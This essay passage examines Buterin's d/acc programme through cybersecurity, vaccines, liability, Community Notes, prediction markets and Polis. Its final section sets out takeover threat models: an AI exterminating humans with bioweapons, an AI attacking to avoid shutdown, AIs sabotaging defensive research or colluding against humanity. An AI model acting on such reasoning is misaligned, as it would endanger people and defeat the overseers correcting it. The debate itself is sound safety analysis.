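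That judgment covers only the attacks the agency knew about. The tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the staff warned that later ones might not be. A week later, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. The November finding is good evidence about this autumn's criminals but much weaker evidence about an attacker with next year's best model.

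Neglect explains most of the incidents the NCSC saw. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. It quotes the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that far too many serious incidents happen because "the fundamentals are not in place". The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of buying "tech on the cheap". Small firms have less money and fewer technical staff to protect themselves, and Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) describes them as a systemic weak point because larger networks depend on them.

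Buterin is more hopeful about software security than most specialists. He expects that programmers will eventually use AI to find every serious bug before they release software, leaving attackers with little to find. The bug-finding part is well under way. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to look for flaws in important software with its Claude Mythos model. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that by June large organisations were disclosing about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws a month, about 3.5 times the record before Mythos.

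Fixes have not kept up with findings from Anthropic's Glasswing project. Using Anthropic's own figures, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings in September, of which developers had fixed 202. Two months later, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. In those two months, the project produced nearly 12,000 new findings and developers made 15 more fixes.

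VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about software flaws. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because developers cannot repair flaws that nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public. Anthropic also did not update its public ledger from May to September, so some repairs may be missing. But even among the public findings, the repair rate is about 3 per cent. Volunteers maintain many of the programs and must first work out whether a report is right. The maintainers of curl, which a huge number of devices use to transfer data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their program.

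A fix also protects nobody until users install it, and Alspach (2026) notes in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that many companies take weeks or months to do so. So far the backlog has done less harm than its size suggests. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited only about 1 per cent of the flaws AI had discovered. This fits the NCSC's account, since attackers have little need for new flaws while old ones remain unpatched.

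### New locks for a quantum computer

Cryptographers, unlike the volunteers, finished their work early. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that protect most internet traffic, and a spy can record messages today and read them once such a machine exists. The American standards agency NIST opened a competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024, before anyone had built such a computer.

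How quickly the new protection spread depended on who had to act. Google switched on quantum-resistant protection in its Chrome browser in 2024, and other browser makers did the same. By late 2025 it covered more than half of the human visits that passed through Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, and probably few of the visitors knew. But a hospital or a bank has to find every place where it relies on the old methods, often inside equipment whose maker no longer supports it or has gone bankrupt. Britain's timetable asks organisations to finish that search by 2028, protect their most important systems by 2031 and complete the change by 2035. On that timetable, the change will have taken nineteen years from the start of the competition, most of them after the mathematics was ready.

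### Safety that no customer buys

Browser makers had a reason to act, and so do airlines. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written on d/acc, argues that markets supply safety well when the danger is immediate and visible and falls on the customer. His example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. After several of them crashed, its sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. He argues that markets supply safety badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over people who took no part in the sale.

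Nielsen uses refrigerators to illustrate the difference between safety that the market supplies and safety that it doesn't. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, and manufacturers replaced it with CFCs to satisfy their customers. CFCs damaged the ozone layer slowly, the harm was spread thinly across everyone, and it took treaties to end it. Nielsen uses the term "non-market" safety for safety that companies have no short-term commercial reason to supply, and he expects much of the safety the world needs against advanced AI to be non-market.

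His distinction explains the record fairly well. An unsafe browser loses users, so its maker hurries to fix it. A restaurant with stale air loses no customers, because someone who falls ill three days later doesn't know where they were infected. A small supplier buys enough security to protect itself and ignores the damage a thief could do through its connection to a larger client. The distinction explains measles less well, because most of the benefit of vaccination goes to the vaccinated child. Parents who refuse the vaccine usually misjudge the risk or distrust the people who describe it, and changing prices will not persuade them.

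In 2023 Nielsen pointed out that d/acc lacked a way to make safety and security more profitable. His example was the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value. He thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Work by Castillo and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2021, supports him. They estimated that existing factory capacity was worth about $5,800 to the world for each course of vaccine it could make in a year, and that further capacity would be worth between $576 and $989 a course. Governments were then paying between $6 and $40 a course. A company that captures so little of the benefit has little reason to build spare factories for the next pandemic.

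### The pace of organisations

Money is only part of the difficulty, as the curl volunteers and the hospitals with old equipment show. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the speed at which AI transforms society depends more on human and organisational change than on what the models can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they also call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI and want it to become central. Two of them made the underlying case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

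The three researchers disagree with people on both sides who treat these obstacles as settled. Technological determinists expect superintelligence to remove them. Buterin comes close to that view with his second-strongest AI and its lamps and filters, though he was borrowing his opponents' assumptions to make the point. Defenders of the status quo stop their analysis once they find an obstacle. In medicine, the researchers' example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think the analysis should begin there, by asking how trials could go faster.

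During the pandemic, Britain improved Covid-19 treatment by getting hospitals to work together to test a drug that was already decades old. The RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020, kept its paperwork short and enrolled patients in ordinary hospitals across the country. Within about a hundred days, it reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, prevented deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29 per cent of those who received the drug died, compared with 41 per cent of those who did not.

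Slow organisations are a worse problem for defence than for most uses of AI because attackers move quickly. A criminal can download a hacking tool without a purchasing committee's approval and can tolerate mistakes, but an AI agent that rearranges a hospital's network may switch off something that keeps patients alive. Defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can, according to the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. If organisational change determines how quickly targets adopt new tools, attackers will have each new generation for some time before most of their targets do. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

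### Standards, mandates and money

A standard defines what counts as adequate protection. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published one for controlling infectious particles in buildings. It sets how much clean air each occupant should have when the risk of infection is high, and owners can meet it with outdoor air, filters or ultraviolet light. They don't have to follow it unless a city or state writes it into a building code. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations for basic protections such as firewalls, software updates and passwords. Only a few per cent of British employers hold a certificate, although the government says that organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92 per cent fewer claims on cyber insurance. Firms that apply are probably careful already, so the scheme itself explains only part of the difference.

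Large companies can spread a security standard without a law by requiring it of their suppliers. Digit reported that ministers had written to the heads of major British companies, including the whole FTSE 350, asking them to do this with Cyber Essentials. Such a requirement would reach the small firms that Chatham House worries about, because they depend on these customers, but the companies can easily ignore a minister's letter.

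A mandate works best when it applies to the few parties that can act for many, as car safety rules applied to manufacturers. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach. From December 2027, anyone who sells a connected product in the EU must design it securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years, or face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. The law largely exempts volunteers who write free software, which is fair to them but does not reduce their backlog.

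Public money can fill that gap. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit set up by Mozilla and other organisations, began issuing free certificates for encrypted websites in 2015. About 40 per cent of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted then, and about 80 per cent five years later. Browser warnings about unencrypted sites also helped. For vaccines, governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries if manufacturers would supply it cheaply for years. Kremer, Levin and Snyder estimated in 2020 that the scheme had helped to immunise 150 million children and save 700,000 lives. The scheme is close to the market change that Nielsen was asking for.

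Buterin proposes a method he calls deep funding. Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects did more for a third and by how much, and competing AI models extend their answers to thousands of projects. He designed it partly because public votes favour visible projects and miss obscure components maintained by a single volunteer. Deep funding should distribute money more sensibly than a public vote does, but someone still has to provide the money.

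### Liability for hijacked machines

Liability is Buterin's main proposal for making people want the defences. He would start with the users of AI, because they decide what it does, and extend liability to the companies that deploy or develop it, because an individual user may be unable to pay for a disaster. Less conventionally, he would also hold people liable if an AI takes over equipment they own or operate, for instance by hacking, and uses it to do something catastrophic. For example, an electricity company whose neglected servers became part of an attack on a hospital would owe the hospital's patients compensation. He expects this to give almost everyone who runs computers or biological equipment a reason to secure them.

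Suppose a firm can secure its servers for 20 a year, and that without the work there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a hijacking that costs the firm 1,000 and other people 4,000. The firm's expected loss is 10, so it does nothing. If the rule makes it compensate the others, its expected loss rises to 50, and it pays the 20. But if everything the firm owns is worth only 1,500, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is 15 and it again does nothing. Buterin chose equipment owners partly because he expected them to be better able to pay than users, which is true of electricity companies but not of most small businesses. For small firms the rule would need compulsory insurance, with insurers charging more to those that skip their updates.

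Courts have pushed an industry towards a neglected defence before. In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most competing owners did not supply them either. In 1932 an American appeals court still held the owners liable, because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A judge could apply similar reasoning to a company that ignores a security update.

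Nielsen's discussion of a tax on dangerous AI points to a weakness in any remedy that works through prices. The tax has to equal the expected harm, but he notes that recent American governments have valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at anywhere from less than $10 to more than $200. For an AI able to wipe out humanity, the right tax would have no upper limit. With liability, officials don't have to predict the harm, because a court measures it afterwards. That helps with ordinary hacking, but nobody could collect damages after the worst catastrophes, and a company has no reason to insure against a loss it would not survive. Buterin also accepts that lawsuits would not restrain armed forces.

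Lawsuits can reduce the supply of a defence. In the early 1980s, growing numbers of American parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, and most of the manufacturers left the market. Congress responded in 1986 by moving most claims to a public fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, and the supply recovered. Lawsuits also do little to promote clean indoor air, because people who catch a disease can seldom prove which building they caught it in.

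## Can tools settle disputes about what is true?

The charge of solutionism fits info defence, the tools meant to help people resist deception, better than any other part of d/acc. In a quarrel over an election or a war, each side thinks the other is spreading lies, so a tool that protects the deceived depends on a judgement about who they are.

Buterin had already admitted that "defence" was a strained word for some of these tools. In January 2025, he treated Community Notes, the correction system on X, as a tool for hostile settings and the discussion site Polis as a tool for people fairly willing to cooperate. He thought prediction markets were useful in both settings.

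Sorting the disputes is more useful than sorting the tools. Some involve fraud, such as a fake cryptocurrency giveaway, which almost everyone would condemn once it was exposed. Others are about facts, such as whether a vaccine causes a disease, and have a right answer even if people resent it. A third kind is a conflict of values, in which people must decide what to do when they accept the same facts but want different things, as they often do over immigration.

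### How Community Notes chooses a note

X users can apply to join Community Notes if their account is at least six months old and has a verified phone number and no recent violations. New contributors earn the right to write notes by first rating other people's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Only contributors can see a proposed note until it passes a test.

Originally a note passed if a high enough share of its ratings were positive, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). That rule favours whichever camp has more raters, so the company replaced it with a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the formula with which it predicts each rating:

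predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The term μ is a general average, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's quality. The last two factors are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. This puts people who rate alike close together, without using labels for who is left-wing or right-wing.

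X's technical guide sets the threshold for displaying a note at a quality score (i_n) of 0.40. The note's viewpoint score must also be between −0.5 and 0.5. The live system adds other filters and several variants of the model.

Suppose 100 equally lenient people rate two notes, 90 of them with a viewpoint of +1 and 10 with −1, and the general average is 0.3. All 90 in the larger camp rate the first note helpful (1), and all 10 in the smaller camp rate it unhelpful (0). A quality of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, since the predicted rating is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller. In each camp, 80 per cent rate the second note helpful, so its viewpoint is 0 and its quality is 0.5. The first note would win a simple vote by 90 to 80, but only the second would appear on X.

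The fitting procedure also penalises high quality scores five times as heavily as strong viewpoints, so a note gets credit for quality only if shared opinions cannot explain its ratings.

The formula measures agreement among raters and does not check whether a note is true, so accuracy depends on the raters' judgement. That judgement has been good enough on at least one subject. Allen and colleagues checked 205 displayed notes about Covid-19 vaccines for the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024 and found 97.5 per cent of them entirely accurate.

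### What a displayed note does

Notes greatly reduce sharing once they appear. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, compared changes in reposting between posts that had displayed notes and similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They found that a note reduced later reposts by 61.2 per cent on average and nearly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of posts without notes that had spread in the same way until the note appeared, and found that notes reduced later reposts by 46.1 per cent.

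Neither study assigned the notes at random, and posts on which raters agree may differ from the rest. But the company's own randomised test found an effect in the same direction. People who saw the notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the misleading posts.

Over a post's whole life the effect is much smaller. Reposts fell by 14.9 per cent in the first study and 11.6 per cent in the second, and Slaughter's team found that views fell by only 5.5 per cent. The notes arrive too late, since the average post in the first study collected half of its reposts within 6.25 hours, while the median note appeared after 18.1 hours. The researchers estimate that reposts would have fallen by 52.3 per cent if every note had appeared two hours after its post.

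Technology can reduce some of this delay. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that notes reach helpful status a median of 6.2 hours after someone writes them. Much of the delay therefore comes before anyone has written a note. X now lets AI programs draft notes, and raters have scored those drafts higher than human-written notes on the same posts. But people still have to rate the drafts, and the number of drafts can grow much faster than the number of raters.

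Reusing approved notes would save raters' time. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, took 340 claims that had received notes on X and found 140 of them repeated on Bluesky, a rival network. For nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts, a helpful note already existed when the post went up. Their automatic matcher was right about 73 per cent of the time. That is promising for a prototype, but it would put more than one note in four on the wrong post.

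### Scams, elections and Gaza

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024 and found that only 10 per cent were ever shown to the public. Of those, 30.2 per cent later disappeared, so about 7 per cent of all notes stayed up. Publishing a note attracts new raters, and those who usually disagree with its author tend to rate it down. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear.

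Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and sorted some of the notes by subject. The share that X displayed varied more than fourfold:

| Subject of the note | Share displayed |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| Covid-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

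Keywords sorted only about a fifth of the notes into categories, so these figures are approximate. The low shares are not all failures. About 71 per cent of notes lean towards their author's own camp, and many of those on immigration are probably arguments that a neutral editor would also reject. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, examined 13 countries and concluded that the system, by design, moderates polarising content too little. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, makes the same criticism about claims that are plainly true or false but contentious. An accurate note on such a claim may fail because one camp dislikes the answer.

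The system also cannot confirm that a disputed post is accurate. Contributors may write notes saying so, but *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that since March 2022 such notes have had no way to reach helpful status. Readers therefore get no help recognising true but unpopular claims. The absence of a note can also mislead them, because psychologists have found that when some false headlines carry warnings, people trust the unmarked ones more.

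Someone has to decide what counts as "people who usually disagree". X's model places everyone on a single scale, which mostly tracks left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions, clearly improves predictions of how people will rate notes. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5 per cent of those whose raters also agreed on the second scale, but only 11.7 per cent of those whose raters were most divided on it. X would display fewer notes if it required agreement on both scales, and more if it accepted agreement on either. Engineers can compute the results of each rule, but deciding which disagreements a correction must bridge is a political choice, which X's engineers currently make.

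A small group of raters also has a lot of influence over Community Notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20 per cent of raters supply 80 per cent of the ratings and that the busiest raters are more partisan than the rest. When they reran X's published code without some of the most active raters, a different set of notes appeared, and the outcome often depended on a few dozen users. Most volunteer projects depend on a small core, and the simulations do not show that these raters abused their position. But the results weaken the claim that Community Notes spreads power widely, which is half of Buterin's reason for admiring it.

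### Betting on the answer

A prediction market rewards people for being right, whether or not anyone agrees with them. A typical contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it sells for 60 cents, traders put the chance at about 60 per cent. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can buy in the hope of a profit, which pushes the price up. In Buterin's story of 2042, people use such a price to judge how seriously to take a new virus.

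Prediction markets have a good but uneven record. Berg, Nelson and Rietz compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa has run since 1988, with 964 polls over five American presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74 per cent of the time. Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last weeks of the 2024 campaign. They found that 93 per cent of those on PredictIt, which capped each trader's stake, did better than chance, against 78 per cent on Kalshi and 67 per cent on Polymarket, where the most money changed hands. Prices for the same event often differed between exchanges at the same time, which should not happen if traders quickly absorb all the available information.

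A prediction market also needs someone to decide the outcome. In 2025 traders on Polymarket staked more than $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket that several news organisations called a suit. Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote among holders of a particular cryptocurrency, and they decided that it was not a suit. If traders can disagree about a jacket that everyone has seen, they will have more trouble agreeing on whether a government deliberately starved a city. A market on that question would need a court or an inquiry to supply the answer, so it could only forecast what the court or inquiry would conclude.

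Markets are therefore useful for factual questions that a trusted body will soon settle. They give little protection against fraud, since the victim has usually paid before anyone could open a market. They cannot settle conflicts of value, as their best-known advocate, the economist Robin Hanson, accepts. He proposed that citizens "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would still settle disputes over values by defining what counts as national welfare, and markets would forecast which policies would increase it.

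### Polis in Taiwan

On Polis, participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. They cannot reply to one another, which removes much of the reward for insults. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that every group supports.

Civic hackers in Taiwan built Polis into a public consultation process called vTaiwan after student protesters occupied the parliament in 2014. Its best-known case, in 2015, concerned Uber, whose unlicensed drivers were competing with taxis. Participants split into camps for and against Uber, but as they kept proposing statements that might win over the other camp, they converged on several demands, including that private cars carrying passengers be registered.

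The government acted on much of this. In 2016 it created a new category of taxi that passengers could hail by app and that did not have to be yellow. The authorities raised the fines for illegal services, Uber suspended its business for two months in 2017, and the two sides were still fighting over its use of rental cars in 2019. Ministers had learned from Polis which rules most people would accept, but they still had to enforce those rules against a company that had not agreed to them.

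In 2016, a vTaiwan discussion about selling alcohol online broke a long deadlock within weeks and led to a draft bill, but online sales remained illegal for years afterwards. By 2018, vTaiwan's organisers counted 26 cases and said that about 80 per cent had led to government action, though this included steps well short of a law. Officials had no duty to follow the results. Taiwan's official petition site, Join, works differently because a rule requires a ministry to answer any petition that 5,000 people support. An algorithm could not have created that obligation.

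Whoever runs a Polis discussion also influences its outcome by choosing the question and the people invited. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 discussions, treats the developer, convener and participants as jointly shaping each one. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied similar methods to Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, who were already committed to looking for common ground. Bridging may well help such people, but it cannot bring in those who refuse to take part.

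Taiwan's dispute over same-sex marriage went through the constitutional court, a referendum and parliament instead. In 2017 the court ruled that gay couples must be able to marry and gave parliament two years to act. In a referendum the next year, about 72 per cent of voters chose to keep the Civil Code's definition of marriage as between a man and a woman. Parliament then left that definition alone and legalised same-sex marriage in a separate law, which neither campaign had asked for. The judges protected a minority that any search for broad agreement would have failed, and the legislators found wording that the majority could accept.

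### Is disagreement a fault to repair?

Defenders of these tools can reply that most political arguments mix facts with values, and that people who agree on more facts have less to argue about. The Uber case supports them, because the discussion revealed agreement that neither camp had noticed. A rule that rewards bridging may also change how people behave. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* reports less polarisation after X dropped its majority rule. Community Notes also does not force agreement, since it leaves a post alone when the raters cannot agree.

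It is less clear how much shared facts make politics easier. During the 2016 American election campaign, Nyhan and colleagues showed people corrections of false statements by Donald Trump. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed.

Some critics deny that disagreement is a defect. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that conflict between values is permanent, and that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to keep fighting for their views. Her argument gives Morozov's defence of political friction a firmer basis. Bridging tools, which look for statements that all camps accept, also favour what people already think. In the United States of 1850, a statement that slavery should end at once would have failed any such test, yet the abolitionists were right to keep demanding it even though it divided the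 country.

This is a strong objection to using bridging to decide what a society should do, but a much weaker one to using it to label a fake giveaway. For a factual note on a divisive subject, the objection's strength is somewhere in between. The Covid-19 notes show that agreement across camps can be a good sign of accuracy, but a lack of agreement is weak evidence that a note is false, because the display rates show that raters withhold agreement from true notes as well as false ones.

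The greater danger comes from how companies use the tool. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States and would use a system modelled on Community Notes. This is the clearest support so far for the premise that work on tools displaces other remedies. Contributors to Community Notes often cite professional fact-checkers, so platforms that replace fact-checkers with such a system take income from organisations it relies on. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found that delays, the small number of published notes and dependence on outside information may limit what the programme can do about misinformation.

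A better algorithm could speed up the notes, but someone would still have to pay a reporter to find out what happened. These tools also all depend on people making up their own minds before they rate, bet or vote, and an AI far more persuasive than any human could corrupt their judgement at that stage.

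## Does defence help against AI takeover or a gradual loss of human power?

*AI 2027*, the forecast that Buterin answered in July 2025, has an ending in which an AI called Consensus-1 controls most of the world by 2030 and finds the remaining humans an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread quietly until they have infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

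Buterin's reply is the fullest case that d/acc could help against such an AI. He set aside the questions of when superhuman AI will arrive and whether it will be hostile. He objected that the forecasters give the leading AI enormous powers but leave everyone else's defences roughly where they are now, even though their own timeline includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that a world with such medicine would also have sensors that detect unknown viruses and wearable devices that make treatments on the spot, so a weapon would be very unlikely to reach nearly everyone unnoticed.

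He conceded that these measures would not protect against every weapon, such as killer drones the size of mosquitoes, and that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But he thought defences could be useful without saving everyone. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would at least partly fail might deter it from trying.

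How well this deterrent works depends on what the AI expects if it does not attack. Suppose it values complete control at 100, defeat at 0 and its present position at 60. It gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent, so defences that cut the chance from 95 per cent to 50 per cent will deter it. But an AI that expects its makers to shut it down next year may value its present position at only 20, and it would still attack with a 50 per cent chance of winning.

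Buterin made his argument conditional on three things. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control them all. That AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. It must also not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

The day after the essay appeared, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, with objections in the margin, and other researchers joined in.

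### Armies, software and persuasion

Kokotajlo accepted that scattered, locally controlled defences might prevent a single blow from killing everyone, but he denied that they would win the war that followed. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China, the two largest economies. He thought governments were unlikely to build those forces with safeguards against their own AI, because governments would already trust their systems and safeguards would slow them down in their race with each other.

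On hacking, Buterin hopes that in the long run developers will find their bugs before attackers do, though he accepts that an attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder would find many at first. He expects the remaining flaws to be mostly in programs where security matters little, or to come from the difficulty of stating what people want a program to do. He adds that if millions of superintelligent AIs cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is much weaker than the forecasters suppose. This reply holds only if some of those AIs are working for the defenders.

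To protect people from AI persuasion, he hopes for a less uniform internet and for personal AI that runs on its owner's device and is loyal to its owner. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone, is an early example. He admits that universal adoption within a few years would be very hard, but suggests that politicians, civil servants and programmers in key companies need the protection most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety movement, commented without having read the essay and asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Kokotajlo said that in the forecast's dark ending, nobody ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. In that ending, the only AI nearly as capable as the leading American one belongs to a Chinese company that has raced just as recklessly, and American leaders would not trust it to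 check their messages.

### Who builds the defences?

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection that applies to all three conditions. In the forecast, AI would produce the defensive technologies, and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. If a defence threatened the coalition's plans, its members could fail to invent it or supply a poor version.

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, replied that this kind of sabotage is risky for the AI. The company's staff could ask it for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts found a good idea that the AI missed, the staff would have some evidence that it was holding back, and they could train it not to. That training might also remove the bad goals behind the sabotage. Davidson doubted that a company would put in this much effort and was unsure how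 much it would help, but he was more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo answered with a comparison to OpenAI. He argued that most people do not want a company to gather unaccountable power, and that outside experts could easily list reforms OpenAI has not made, yet these omissions do not convince the public that the company is acting in bad faith because there is always an innocent explanation. He expected a hostile AI to fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

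Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought the comparison understated the power of a company's staff, who control their AI much more directly than a few campaigners control OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that a company whose people all wanted d/acc and distrusted their AI would be in a different position. He had been imagining leaders who trusted their AI and worried about China and terrorists instead. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a company's leaders will distrust their AI before they depend on it. Buterin's programme does not settle that, although the rules he supports to make laboratories more open would help outsiders notice whether they do.

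### Six months behind

Defenders could avoid the problem by using a different company's AI. Kokotajlo agreed that a rival with a trustworthy superintelligence could stop any particular plan, including the biological one. But he feared that a six-month lead might be too large to overcome, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the weaker one had missed or sabotage its work. He also expected the leading companies to merge with competitors or drive them out of business. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the lead, but he thought that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months.

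Davidson replied that a six-month lead matters less if the attacker has to build things. If the leading AI needs three years to build the factories and robots for a takeover, a defender whose AI reaches the same level six months later still has two and a half years to use it. But the defenders need buildings, filters and secure computers too, and the record of vaccines and software updates suggests they will be slow. Davidson's argument applies best to a takeover that needs an army, and much less to an engineered virus or a campaign of persuasion.

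He also concluded that if defence can work from behind, a world in which only one company learns to make AI safe is much less dangerous than it looks, and that this is a reason not to merge every project into one. How much the extra companies help depends on how different they are. If each of five companies had an independent 20 per cent chance of building a trustworthy AI, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 67 per cent. Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would probably train their systems with similar methods on similar data. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

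Finnveden feared that several hostile AIs would join forces, overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they wouldn't also make deals with humans. A single AI that sided with humans could inform on the rest, and humans can offer it rewards through courts and contracts that humans already have reasons to respect. An AI plotting a coup is breaking the law and lying, which makes its promises to fellow plotters less believable, and revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win.

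Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that a superintelligence could abandon the deal as soon as it no longer needed people, who would have no way to enforce it. Finnveden favoured offering deals but thought humans would probably not offer enough and would at some point be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. An offer could still improve deterrence by making peace worth more to the AI. In the earlier example, an AI that valued its position at 20 would no longer attack at a 50 per cent chance of victory if a believable offer raised that value above 50. Humans could make such an offer by giving up little if a small share of the world's resources gives the AI most of what it wants, but doing so is nearly impossible if it wants as much as it can get.

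Kokotajlo granted that real events would probably be messier than his forecast and that defence has better prospects if powerful AI comes later. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario running to 2035 that showed who would build each defence and when, and predicted that he would find it difficult. Buterin had called his own arguments speculative. They do show that the forecast assumes an easy victory for the AI, which is not certain, but the thread shows that they depend on people having at least one capable AI they can trust.

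### Every weapon, in time

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, wrote two papers in 2025 that reject d/acc as a main strategy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider whether d/acc could make it safe for private companies to keep developing AI under light regulation, with powerful models eventually reaching many people. They call it "reckless" to rely on defences being strong enough and arriving quickly enough. They expect some new technologies, such as biological weapons, to be much easier to use than to stop.

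They also stress that the defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were ten such weapons, and defenders had an independent 95 per cent chance of being able to stop each one, their chance of being able to stop all ten would be only about 60 per cent. Deterrence cannot make up for this because some attackers would be terrorists willing to die. Buterin's argument about partial failure concerns a powerful AI with a position to protect, so it doesn't apply to such attackers.

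Barnett and Scher concede that speeding up defence could avoid some risks in practice, and they list research that would help, including ways to monitor companies that make DNA to order. They think strict controls on the supply of dangerous materials would make the strategy more viable but would need much more government involvement. Buterin thinks people would get round similar guards on biological synthesis machines.

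In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) focus on timing. They accept that defence may win in the long run in some fields, and that it may eventually be possible to secure every critical computer system. But they expect AI to be able to attack those systems before anyone has finished securing them. Buterin agrees that there will be a dangerous period. People have been slow to repair the flaws that AI has found, which suggests that this period could be long, although attackers have so far used few of those flaws.

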